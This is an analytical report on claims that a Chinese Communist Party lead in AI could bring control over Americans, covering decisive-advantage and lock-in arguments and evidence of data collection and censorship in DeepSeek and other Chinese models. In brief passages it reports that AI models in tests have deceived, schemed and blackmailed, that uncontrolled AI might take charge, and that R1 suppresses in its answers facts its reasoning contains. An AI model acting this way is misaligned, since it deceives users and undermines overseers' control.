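# Could a Chinese Communist Party lead in AI bring authoritarian control of Americans? The argument, its evidence and its critics

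## What is being claimed, and what the claim depends on

Some leaders of American AI companies, US officials and writers argue that if the Chinese Communist Party led the world in artificial intelligence, it could watch, coerce or even rule people in the United States. In its fullest form, the argument starts from the idea that AI will soon do work that governments have always needed large numbers of soldiers, police officers, censors and informers to do. A government with the best AI could therefore control its own population with few helpers, and overpower other countries too. China has an authoritarian government, a large surveillance system and the only AI industry close to the American one. If it took the lead, the control that people in China live under could extend to Americans. Most people who make this argument conclude that the United States must stay ahead, and many of them want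 to keep China from getting advanced chips.

The *party-state* is the Chinese Communist Party together with the government, courts, police and army it directs. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. *Compute* means the chips and computing time that developers use to train and run AI models. *Export controls* are US and allied limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. *Superintelligence* is AI far better than the best people at nearly everything.

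### How the claim developed

In August 2020, Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, gave an early warning in the Belfer Center's *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* They called China a full-spectrum peer of the United States in AI and expected it to pull ahead after about five years. They had in mind mostly face and speech recognition, mobile payments and drones, using data from 1.4 billion people. They described this AI as "a powerful tool for autocratic control", but they meant control of Chinese people. They feared that Americans would lose an economic and military contest.

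Schmidt also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up and whose members included Safra Catz of Oracle and Andrew Jassy of Amazon. Its *Final Report* (2021) warned that adversaries were harvesting data on Americans' beliefs, behavior and biology to "manipulate or coerce individuals". The commissioners thought China could become the world's AI leader within a decade and called for allied export controls on chipmaking equipment.

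The best-known slogan dates from June 2023, when Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI start-ups, wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that the "single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance". He expected the Party to spread its methods through 5G networks, loans from its Belt and Road program of overseas construction, and apps such as TikTok. His remedy was to let American companies build AI as fast as they could. On a podcast the next month, he described a danger mostly to people ruled by other autocrats. *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’* (Mollman 2023) reports his remark that Chinese suppliers tell a president or prime minister their equipment will help "better control your population".

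In 2024 the argument entered AI companies' policy positions. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in the Washington Post that July that either the United States and its allies or authoritarian governments would shape AI, and that there was "no third option", as Ma (2024) reported in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat ‘authoritarian AI’*. Altman also warned that authoritarian regimes in the lead would force US companies to share user data. The full sentence, which OODA Loop (2024) reprinted, says that the regimes would find new ways of spying on "their own citizens", not Americans, and would build cyberweapons to use against other countries. A month before Altman's article, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had published a much stronger version of the argument, about conquest by superintelligence, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter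 of *Situational Awareness*.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since made the argument central to its case for export controls. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company in the US Senate, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the biggest controllable factor that could let the Party close the gap. In January 2026 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of a "global totalitarian dictatorship" in *The Adolescence of Technology*, and in May the company described a good and a bad future in *2028* (2026).

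All of these speakers have a stake in the debate. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with Chinese developers. On the other side, Nvidia makes the chips that the export controls keep out of China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that it "does not matter" which country gets there first. Sean Durns, a foreign affairs analyst, attacks that remark in the Washington Examiner's *China must not be allowed to win the AI arms race*.

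### Four meanings of "control of Americans"

People who warn of Chinese control over Americans have at least four different things in mind.

The gravest claim is that AI would give China such an edge in weapons, hacking and industry that the US government could not refuse its demands. At the extreme, the Party would govern Americans outright. Gordon Chang, a writer on China, described to Fox News a world "ruled by one person in Beijing". Coercion short of that is easier to picture. In the bad future that Anthropic describes, Chinese army hackers have access to critical US infrastructure and could disrupt it at will, which would give China strong leverage in any crisis. But a US government that backed down in a crisis would still control its own territory, and its citizens might go on voting, publishing and protesting as before. Coercion of the United States and control of Americans' daily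 lives therefore need separate evidence.

A different worry is surveillance and intimidation of individuals on US soil. Researchers call a government's surveillance, threats or violence against people living in other countries *transnational repression*. It often works through relatives. Aschenbrenner mentions families whom Chinese police have brought in because a child overseas attended a protest. Durns makes a much broader claim in the Washington Examiner, that China could extend what it learned from subjugating Uyghurs and Tibetans "even into American homes". Pressure on several thousand exiles and students would be a serious wrong, but it would be much narrower than surveillance of the whole American population.

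Another form of control is influence over what Americans read and say. James Czerniawski of the campaign group Americans for Prosperity told Fox News that a dominant China could export its suppression of speech to the United States indirectly. In the same report, Michael Capps, the head of the AI company Diveplane, said that the National Basketball Association and Hollywood already avoid offending the Chinese market, and that a Netflix under Chinese ownership would drop certain themes. Amodei describes a more distant possibility, a personal AI agent that learns about its user over years and shapes all of that user's opinions. In these examples, the owner of a product decides what it shows, or a company censors itself to keep a market, without anyone having to threaten an American.

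The last meaning is leverage through technology that Americans depend on. A supplier can cut off a product, degrade it or attach conditions to it, and the threat grows the harder it is for customers to switch. Anthropic imagines cheap Chinese models and data centers spreading around the world, chiefly in poorer countries, and giving the Party influence over the markets that use them. Some Americans already use Chinese models. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, points out in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026) that the US start-up Perplexity lets subscribers choose a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Perplexity also used to offer a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that developers had retrained to remove the censorship, which suggests that people can use a Chinese model without submitting to Chinese control.

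### The five steps of the full argument

To get from Chinese progress in AI to Party rule over Americans, five things have to be true.

1. **China reaches a lead, or at least parity, in the AI that matters.** Writers disagree about which AI that is and how much of it is enough. The Belfer Center essay counted patents, supercomputers, cameras and payment apps; recent versions count frontier models. Aschenbrenner has in mind a lead in superintelligence of a year or more, or possibly of months. In Anthropic's bad future, by contrast, Chinese models are still a few months behind American ones, which is not far from where the company placed them in May 2026. The danger there comes from faster adoption by China's army and economy.

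2. **The Party can direct that AI.** Allison and Schmidt quote Xi Jinping, the Party's leader, as saying that "the Party leads everything". Yet companies build China's models, and a breakthrough in a company's laboratory helps the army or the police only once they get hold of it. Anthropic assumes that this would happen at once. Had a Chinese laboratory been first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which finds software flaws and combines them into attacks, the Party would in the company's view have had first access. Ding grants that there is something in this, since Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might oblige a laboratory to share such a capability. He also cites a study that found the rules unclear about who must report what.

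3. **AI lets a few people watch and coerce many.** Rulers have so far depended on human enforcers, and Amodei stresses that humans often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. Software that reads every message, and machines that patrol and arrest, would not refuse an order. This step is about how a government holds down a population it already rules.

4. **This power reaches people in the United States.** A police force can knock on doors only where it operates. To affect someone in Ohio, the Party needs some other hold: a threat to the US government, a relative in China, a hacked phone, an app, a product the person cannot easily replace. Several of the texts pass over this step quickly. Amodei, who ranks the Party first among the actors he worries about, also writes that the Chinese people are the most likely to suffer from its AI-enabled repression. Ding calls it "a big leap"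 from China keeping pace in AI to entrenched repression around the world.

5. **The Party uses the power that way, and nobody can stop it.** Intention and irresistible strength are separate matters, and the argument requires both. On intention, Aschenbrenner admits, "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP", and argues from the Party's record instead. Capps told Fox News that China has generally concentrated on its own borders, though less so in recent years. On strength, the full argument assumes a *decisive advantage*, meaning a lead in power so large that no rival, even a nuclear-armed one, could resist its holder. Many versions add *lock-in*, a state of affairs such as a dictatorship that can no longer be undone from inside or outside. Short of that, Americans could deter an attack, ban a product, expel an agent or catch up.

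Because the full argument requires all five steps, doubts about each one add up quickly. Suppose a reader gives each step a 70 percent chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold. The chance that all five hold is then 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17 percent. These figures are only an illustration, and a 17 percent risk of permanent dictatorship would still be alarming. The size of China's lead matters so much because it affects more than one step. Having superintelligence years before anyone else would make both the fourth step and the "cannot be stopped" half of the fifth much more likely, while a lead of a few months in ordinary commercial models would make them only slightly more likely.

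### Which meanings need a Chinese lead

Only outright rule needs every step. The others need fewer, and three of them need no lead in AI.

| Meaning of "control" | What has to be true | Does China need a lead? |
|---|---|---|
| Outright rule over Americans | All five steps | Yes, a very large one |
| Military coercion of the US government | All but cheap mass repression; the US must be unable to resist the particular demand | Disputed: a lead, or parity with faster military use |
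| Surveillance and intimidation on US soil | The party-state can reach particular people and wants to; AI lowers the cost | No |
| Influence over what Americans read and say | The Party can steer a product or a market that Americans care about, and does so | No |
| Leverage through technology | Americans depend on a Chinese supplier that the Party can direct, and the Party uses the dependence | No, a large market share is enough |

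People who make the claim have often treated the lesser forms as possible without a Chinese lead. The NSCAI commissioners described the harvesting of Americans' data as already happening, in the same pages where they judged that China had not yet overtaken the United States. Andreessen listed TikTok among the Party's channels the same summer he put China about a year behind, according to Fox Business' *Venture capitalist Marc Andreessen*. In Anthropic's bad future, the Chinese models that win customers abroad are weaker than the American ones and sell because they are cheaper.

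Keeping the American lead would therefore not remove these dangers, which need different remedies. The NSCAI commissioners recommended countering data harvesting with a national data protection law, safer government databases and closer screening of foreign investments, none of which depends on who has the better model. Proof of one kind of control is also not proof of another. A documented case of Chinese agents harassing a dissident in New York is some evidence of the Party's reach and its willingness to use it, but very little evidence about whether it could ever govern the city. Finding conquest by superintelligence far-fetched is likewise no reason to dismiss the harassment.

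Supporters and critics of the military coercion argument disagree about whether China could coerce the United States with AI that was only as good as America's. In a January 2025 post that Ding quotes, Amodei argued that even with equal AI systems, China could probably put more talent, capital and focus into military uses, and that this could help it take "a commanding lead on the global stage". Ding replies that China is slower than the United States at spreading new technologies through its economy and armed forces. If Ding is right, China would need a lead in AI, perhaps a large one, to coerce the United States by force.

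## The argument that a decisive AI lead would let one party rule others

Outright rule over Americans would require a very large Chinese lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner's "The Free World Must Prevail", from *Situational Awareness*, gives the most detailed account of how such a lead could arise. Aschenbrenner argues that once AI can do the work of scientists and engineers, a country could run billions of copies of it day and night, each much smarter than the best human scientist, and put many of them to work on weapons. He thinks this could squeeze a century of military progress into less than ten years. At that speed, an army would go from horses and rifles to modern tanks in a couple of years, to nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and to stealth aircraft and precision weapons soon after.

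### From faster research to military dominance

Aschenbrenner's example of such a gap in battle is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and it roughly matched the American-led coalition in troops and tanks. The coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, by his estimate: guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and lost over 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner concludes that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

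If AI compressed a century of progress into ten years, each year would bring ten years of progress, so a country two or three years ahead in superintelligence would be 20 to 30 years ahead in weapons. The conclusion depends on that rate. If AI only doubled the speed of military research, a three-year lead would amount to six years, far less than the gap in the Gulf War.

The 1991 Gulf War is good evidence that an army a generation ahead can rout a large opponent, but weaker evidence that it can conquer one. The coalition bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before the ground war, Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition did not try to take over the country, which Saddam Hussein ruled until 2003.

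Aschenbrenner expects robots to build the new weapons. He writes that fully automated labor could push economic growth into the tens of percent a year, and that robot factories could produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. An economy that grew by 30 percent a year would be almost 14 times as large after a decade. But the lead he has in mind is much shorter than a decade, so this part of the argument works only if the rival is slow to automate its own factories or the leader finds a way to stop it from doing so.

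He has a different argument for a lead of a few months. If AI improved very fast, months could separate systems roughly as capable as people from systems far beyond them. The leading side might then strike before building a new army, by hacking the other side's forces to disable them or by threatening every opposing official with a small swarm of drones.

Aschenbrenner believes even a nuclear arsenal would not protect a country that was behind in AI, because better sensors could find its submarines and tiny drones could sabotage its missiles. Amodei thinks nuclear deterrence might hold but considers it too risky to rely on, partly because a takeover by surveillance and propaganda might never reach a point where a nuclear response made sense.

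Amodei illustrates a decisive lead with a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he asks readers to imagine that 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appear somewhere in the world around 2027 and can think ten times as fast as everyone else. If one country's military owned them all and no other country had anything similar, he writes, the contest would be like a war between humans and mice.

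One objection is that other countries would defend themselves, using drones against drones and AI to repair software. Amodei answers that such defenses would work only for a country with comparably powerful AI. The argument then depends on whether the country in second place can keep up. He fears that it could not, because each generation of AI helps to build the next. This feedback is the most important assumption in both men's arguments. If it is strong, a small lead grows until nobody can close it. But the lead and the military advantage both stay small if the feedback is weak or the follower can quickly copy the leader's advances.

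### Ruling without human helpers

Governing a country is harder than defeating it, because the people who carry out a ruler's orders can refuse them, leak plans or join a revolt. The three texts agree most closely on this point. Anthropic writes in *2028* that dependence on human enforcers has historically limited the reach of authoritarian rule, and that powerful AI may remove this limit. Aschenbrenner describes what could replace human enforcers: millions of robotic police officers, AI systems that test each citizen's loyalty with near-perfect lie detection, and an army programmed to obey a single leader. He argues that such a leader would no longer have to fear coups or popular uprisings.

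Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman state the reasoning more exactly in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) by distinguishing two ways in which people inside a country bring down its government. In the first, the army or the security services launch a coup or stand aside while others do. In the second, rebels win even though the government's supporters fight them. Replacing those supporters with loyal machines would make desertion impossible, but the government would still need overwhelming force to defeat rebels who were otherwise strong enough to win.

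Amodei lists four tools that worry him most. The first is a swarm of millions or billions of armed drones, which could beat any army and follow every citizen around. The second is surveillance by AI that can break into almost any computer, read the world's electronic messages and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who never said so openly. The third is the personal propaganda described earlier. He takes current cases of "AI psychosis" and of people with AI girlfriends as signs that today's models already have a strong psychological influence. The fourth is a "virtual Bismarck", an AI adviser that would plan a government's diplomacy and military strategy and work out how best to use the other three tools.

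The threat to Americans depends on which tool the Party uses. A hostile force could patrol American streets with drones only after a conquest, because it would first need to control the airspace, but it could use hacking and propaganda from abroad. With far better AI, the Party might be able to read most of what Americans write to each other even while the US government kept full control of its territory. To punish anyone for what they wrote, it would still need some power over that person.

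Amodei supports arming democracies with AI against autocracies, and he accepts that drones and strategic advice have legitimate uses in defense. He would forbid democratic governments from using AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home.

The argument depends on AI systems obeying whoever controls them. Aschenbrenner writes of a police force programmed to be perfectly obedient, yet in the same chapter he warns that nobody yet knows how to make sure that superhuman AI can be trusted. Amodei's essay has the same tension, because he reports earlier in it that AI models in tests have deceived, schemed and resorted to blackmail, and he calls training them more an art than a science. A dictator who replaced the police with such systems might find that they were unreliable too. Finnveden and colleagues accept that the problem is unsolved, though they suspect that enough time and effort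 would solve it. They also point out that failure would probably not bring freedom, because if people keep building more capable AI without learning to control it, the AI systems themselves may end up in charge.

A decisive AI lead could also threaten the Party itself. The obedient army Aschenbrenner describes answers to one person, and a leader who could rule without helpers would not need the Party's roughly 100 million members. The result might be personal rule by whoever controlled the AI, with the Party among the first victims.

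### Why these writers put the Party first

Amodei ranks possible abusers of AI by their access to the technology, their existing political power and their record of repression. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first because China is second only to the United States in AI, has an autocratic government and already runs a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies with leading AI industries come second, where AI could help officials get around safeguards. Undemocratic countries with large data centers are third. AI companies are fourth, which Amodei finds "somewhat awkward" to say as the head of one.

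Amodei's ranking is about who could build an AI dictatorship, and he offers little evidence that the Party plans to impose one on Americans. He thinks an AI dictatorship may be the default outcome inside China and concedes that Chinese people are the most likely victims. He also says at the start of the essay that nothing in it is meant to convey certainty "or even likelihood".

Aschenbrenner says that he does not know the Party's intentions and that, even with superintelligence, it might behave responsibly and leave other countries alone. He is unwilling to rely on that, citing the Party's reverence for Mao, its detention of a million Uyghurs, its suppression of Hong Kong's freedoms, its threats against Taiwan and its pursuit of a China-centered world order. Most of that record concerns people the Party rules or claims the right to rule, so it is better evidence of how the Party treats opponents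 under its control than of whether it would want to govern 340 million Americans.

He adds a reason that would apply to any government. He expects anyone who holds superintelligence to feel a terrible temptation to crush dissent and make their own plan permanent. He writes that he does not know what the right values are, so he does not base his case on the superiority of American ones. He trusts systems in which people can experiment, compete and correct their mistakes.

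Aschenbrenner and Amodei also differ on what should happen to the Party if the United States wins. Aschenbrenner would wait until an American victory was certain and then offer China a deal that left the Party in power. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, while China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI. Amodei wants democracies to use their intelligence services, with AI, to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He also raises the possibility that autocracy will become an unacceptable form of government once powerful AI exists, much as feudalism became unworkable after the industrial revolution.

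### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In May 2026, four months after Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei's essay had caused a stir, his company, Anthropic, turned the argument into a policy program. The company expects transformative AI to arrive by 2028 and describes two ways the contest with China might stand by then. It judges the contest on four fronts: how capable each side's models are, which it considers most important; how fast each country puts them to use at home; whose AI the rest of the world uses; and how well each society stays stable through the economic upheaval.

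In the good scenario, Washington has tightened its controls on chips and stopped Chinese laboratories from copying American models. American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. When an American laboratory makes an advance in 2028 as large as the one Anthropic attributes to its Mythos Preview, China does not match it until 2029 or 2030. American security teams use the time to fix weaknesses that Chinese hackers would have exploited. Other countries build on American AI, and Beijing has more reason to bargain over AI safety and trade.

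In the bad scenario, Washington has left the loopholes open or loosened the controls. Chinese models stay a few months behind American ones, but China gains ground through faster adoption and cheap exports. Anthropic calls this situation neck-and-neck, although in its summary it writes of Chinese firms "even overtaking America".

In this scenario, the harm Anthropic names inside the United States is Chinese hackers' access to critical infrastructure, not Chinese rule over Americans. The paper opens with automated repression, but by the end the people exposed to it are those in China and in countries whose rulers buy Chinese surveillance technology. Anthropic also rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has won for good, whereas Aschenbrenner fears that being months behind could mean being behind forever. The 2028 paper therefore claims much less than his chapter does, and it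 gives much less support to the idea that the Party could rule the United States.

The scenario depends on how quickly governments adopt AI. Anthropic assumes that a government can deploy a new AI capability "in weeks, not years". If armed forces take years, as Jeffrey Ding's work on China's slow adoption would suggest, being only a few months behind in models would help China little.

The company asks for three things:

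- **Tighter control of compute.** The government would spend more on catching chip smugglers, restrict chipmaking equipment further, and stop Chinese companies from using banned chips in foreign data centers, which current law allows because it covers the sale of chips and not remote access to them.
- **Action against distillation**, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger model. Congress could make clear that doing this without permission is illegal, and American laboratories could share what they know about attempts.
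- **Promotion of American AI abroad**, so that Chinese suppliers find fewer customers.

None of these measures would directly protect the infrastructure at risk in the bad scenario, though Anthropic expects the lead itself to help by giving defenders better tools than attackers. All three would also hurt the company's Chinese competitors. When Amodei's essay came out, The Decoder reported that critics accused Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, and that others pointed to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon. The company's commercial interests are a reason to check its claims against other evidence, but they do not make the claims false.

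In all three texts, a lead also gives time for safety work. Aschenbrenner thinks a country two months ahead would rush through the most dangerous stage of AI development, while one two years ahead could stop for six months to test its systems. Amodei likewise wanted to deny China chips so that democracies could use part of their lead to proceed more cautiously. In January 2026 he still called substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", since authoritarian countries would carry on, but by September he was calling for a slowdown himself.

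### How a dictatorship could become permanent

Some writers rank this danger with human extinction because lock-in would remove the hope of recovery that people have had under past conquest and tyranny. The economist Bryan Caplan examined the idea in *The totalitarian threat* (2008), well before the current generation of AI, using a strict definition of totalitarianism. In the chapter's opening pages, he writes that totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but needed only a small fraction of that brutality to stay in power. They used the rest to remake human beings into willing servants.

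Those governments did not last. In extracts he posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan writes that Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted less than thirteen years, that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to relatively normal lives after Mao died. So the Party has already moved away from totalitarian rule once, because its leader died. Caplan asks whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky.

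Caplan answers that a regime can last only if each generation of leaders hands power to people who believe in it as firmly as they do. But as long as freer countries exist, the regime must let its future leaders learn from them or fall behind, and what those leaders see abroad may destroy their faith in the system. His two greatest fears were therefore technology that solved the problem of succession and movement toward a world government, which would leave no freer country to compare with. On his account, the survival of a free and prosperous United States is one of the obstacles to permanent dictatorship in China.

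Finnveden and colleagues go through the forces that have unsettled governments in the past and ask what AGI would do to each of them.

| What has unsettled governments | Example | How AGI could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Spanish invaders and their local allies destroyed the Aztec empire after about a century | One government or alliance controls the world, so no outsider is left |
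| Aging and death | Soviet and Chinese policy changed after Stalin and Mao died | Medicine stops aging, or AI systems that do not die take over |
| Technology that favors new values | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | The ruler is already so far ahead that no invention lets a rival catch up |
| Rebellion from within | Soldiers launch a coup or refuse to stop one | Loyal machines do the work of soldiers and police |

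It is unclear how much aging and death matter in practice, according to the paper, and the two sources it cites point in different directions. Caplan thought succession was by far the biggest cause of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China. An analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicates that without aging the average dictator would hold power for only about four more years, apparently because most dictators lose power before they reach old age.

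The paper then explains how a government could keep its aims unchanged for a very long time. Written laws leave gaps, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about a modern dilemma. A stored AI mind that had learned its makers' wishes in detail could answer such questions indefinitely. To protect it from damage, the government would keep several copies and follow the majority. If each copy independently had a 1 percent chance of random damage in a given year, most of the copies would fail in the same year about once in 3,400 years with three copies, and about once in 100,000 years with five. The government could repair a damaged copy long before that.

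An AI system that keeps learning might gradually develop different values, even if its original state is stored intact. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting a copy from that original state whenever an important decision comes up, briefing it, and letting it judge. A very cautious regime could also forbid any line of thought that might change its systems' values, or halt technological progress altogether. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure that such drift can be prevented than that the original state can be preserved. They conclude that a regime with uncontested military and economic dominance could probably last for millions of years, but they do not estimate how likely anyone is to gain such dominance or to use it in this way.

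Others have estimated the risk. Caplan gave a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. Recalling that estimate on Econlib (2008), he added that he had never lost a night's sleep over it. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the career advice organization 80,000 Hours puts the risk at less than 1 percent, based on what it calls a highly simplified calculation. Both figures are informed guesses, and they cover every possible totalitarian regime, so the chance that the Chinese Communist Party in particular would lock in its rule over Americans must be smaller than either.

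80,000 Hours suggests that totalitarianism may be most likely to shape the long-term future through a government entrenching itself in one great power, rather than conquering the world. Amodei describes a similar world, divided into autocratic spheres as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which several governments have powerful AI, none can defeat the others, and each represses its own population. The Party could entrench itself this way in China without ever leading the United States in AI.

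## The argument that Chinese AI products would carry Party control to American users

Many US officials and legislators argue that if Americans and their allies came to rely on Chinese models, apps and data centers, the Party would gain Americans' data, some influence over what they read, and the power to threaten to cut off access. This more modest argument requires neither superintelligence nor a Chinese lead.

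Sam Altman warned in July 2024 that authoritarian governments would "force U.S. companies and those of other nations to share user data", but his warning assumed that those governments were ahead in AI. Six months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a free model that performed nearly as well on reasoning tasks as the best American ones. DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app in the United States, as Fortune (2025) reported, and politicians could point to a Chinese AI product that Americans were already using.

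In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that partnering with authoritarian governments on technology meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". His examples were cheap, subsidized exports such as security cameras and 5G equipment. In March OpenAI told the White House in a submission that DeepSeek was "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available" and warned that the Party could compel the company to manipulate its models to cause harm. In April the House Select Committee on China published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report backed by the committee's leaders from both parties. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman, called the app "a weapon in the Chinese Communist Party's arsenal" in the press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025).

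OpenAI, a competitor of DeepSeek, gave the committee evidence that DeepSeek had copied its models. DeepSeek formally belongs to its founder, Liang Wenfeng, who also founded the hedge fund High-Flyer. Whether the company is "state-controlled" therefore depends on what the Party can order a private company to do.

### Data

DeepSeek's app collects users' prompts, the chatbot's answers, the personal details users give at sign-up, and device data, according to the Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek*. The House committee adds that the app records the way a person types. Geopolitical Monitor quotes DeepSeek's privacy policy, in which the company says it will "directly collect, process and store" personal data in China, and its terms of service, which put users under the law of mainland China.

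Under the National Intelligence Law of 2017, Chinese organizations and citizens must support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to cooperate when the police or state security agencies need data to protect national security or investigate crimes. Lawyers disagree about how far these duties extend. In 2018 the telecom company Huawei gave US regulators an opinion by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, which argued that Chinese law does not let the government order a company to plant spying tools in its equipment. Critics reply that the limits written into the laws offer little protection, because a company that wants to refuse has no independent court to turn to. The dispute matters most for equipment and subsidiaries abroad, and much less for DeepSeek's chat records, because those are already in China.

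A separate worry is that the Chinese government could use security flaws in Chinese apps to break into users' phones. Since 2021, makers of network products in China have had to report flaws in their own products to the industry ministry within two days, so the government may learn of a flaw before the maker has fixed it. It is much less clear whether an AI company must also report the flaws its model finds in other companies' software. Jeffrey Ding pointed to this uncertainty in the case of Claude Mythos Preview.

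In February 2025, Fortune reported that security researchers had found heavily disguised code on DeepSeek's web login page that could send some login information to China Mobile, a state-owned phone company that the federal government has barred from operating in the United States. The committee emphasized this connection but acknowledged that nobody had confirmed how much data passed through it. A later study examined the network traffic of several Chinese chatbots. According to a summary by Lantern, which makes tools for getting around internet censorship, DeepSeek, Kimi, Doubao and Baidu's chatbot stayed connected to servers in China throughout a chat and sent them user and session identifiers. Baidu's also sent the full text of the user's question in some requests.

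A company based in China would probably use servers there anyway, so this traffic is weak evidence of spying. It does show that the Chinese police could obtain the data. Neither the committee nor these researchers documented a case in which Chinese officials used an American's chats with DeepSeek against that person.

Defenders of the apps point out that American technology companies collect similar data, and that data brokers sell much of it. In 2023 researchers at Duke University bought records on serving members of the US military from brokers for as little as 12 cents each. Congress has since banned brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to companies under Chinese control, though a buyer in a third country may be able to resell it. Chinese hackers can also steal data that Chinese companies cannot collect, so banning one app would cut off only one of several sources.

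Still, chat records differ from a broker's file because people ask chatbots about illnesses, lawsuits and marriages, and paste in work documents. A retired teacher in Ohio whose questions about back pain end up in Hangzhou has lost some privacy, but Chinese police can do little with the questions. A Uyghur exile in Virginia who asks DeepSeek for help with a speech, however, may be putting relatives in danger.

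### Speech

China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, forbid AI services from producing content that incites people to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system. Prokerala's *Chinese AI models lack credible data due to censorship* (2026) reports that a model open to the public must uphold "core socialist values" and pass a state security review. The rules cover services for the public inside China. A company could sell an uncensored version abroad, but foreigners often get a model trained for the Chinese market.

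The figure that American politicians quote most often comes from Promptfoo, a Silicon Valley security company. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Promptfoo put 1,156 questions to DeepSeek in January 2025, and that R1 refused or deflected about 85 percent of them. Promptfoo had chosen subjects that are sensitive in China. According to the committee's report, DeepSeek alters or suppresses 85 percent of its answers on sensitive topics. The press release leaves out the limit to sensitive topics and gives the figure as "more than 85%" of DeepSeek's responses.

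The US government's own tests produced smaller numbers. In September 2025, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Its political test had 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS's *Study Flags Security Gaps and CCP Alignment in Chinese DeepSeek AI Models*. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Party narratives as the American models. The newest DeepSeek model tested, V3.1, repeated them in 5 percent of its answers in English and 12 percent in Chinese, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to promote American AI and said they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

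CAISI expanded the test that autumn and applied it to Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The new score was the average share of Party talking points that a model agreed with. Kimi scored about 26 percent in Chinese, as high as DeepSeek's most censored model, but 7 percent in English and close to zero in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI warned against comparing these scores with the September ones. Its May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) covers capability and cost but contains no censorship results, so CAISI's political scores are for models at least about a year old.

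Other researchers have examined what the censorship consists of. China Media Project (2025), which studies Chinese journalism and propaganda, asked R1 in Chinese how many children died in the badly built schools that collapsed in the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, and got an answer that resembled state media. The group also found that when asked sensitive questions in Chinese, DeepSeek's V3 gave complete answers 52 percent of the time and R1 only 30 percent. An update of R1 in May 2025 gave more stock replies that resembled statements by Party representatives. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara compared R1's visible reasoning with its final answers to 646 sensitive prompts. Facts often appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, because the model's training kept it from passing them on.

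Inaccurate answers may matter more than refusals because they are harder for users to notice. For *Inside the Black Box* (2026), researchers at Stanford and Princeton put 145 political questions to four Chinese and five American models, more than 100 times each. DeepSeek's answers were inaccurate 22 percent of the time, and no American model's rate exceeded 10 percent. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the gap between Chinese and American models was larger than the gap between languages.

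The tests of the newest models date from autumn 2026, and their results differ. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports a test by Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, on 967 sensitive topics. Models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers in 17 to 41 percent of cases. Otherwise they repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused. Vals AI, an American company that tests models, asked 25 recent and older models hundreds of questions about China and got more mixed results. In Ozerov's *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (2026), the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash began its answer with "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights.

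Ozerov found that most recent Chinese models rarely refuse to answer and are more likely to endorse the official position in a normal-looking answer. They favor Beijing's position more in Chinese than in English, and usually less when the user's instructions place them at a company in the United States. American models shift in the same direction when the language changes, but by much less. Waight and Yang (2026) similarly found that models tend to describe a country with little press freedom more favorably when people ask in that country's language. Some of this bias may therefore come from the large amount of censored Chinese text that every developer trains on, rather than from orders to the developer.

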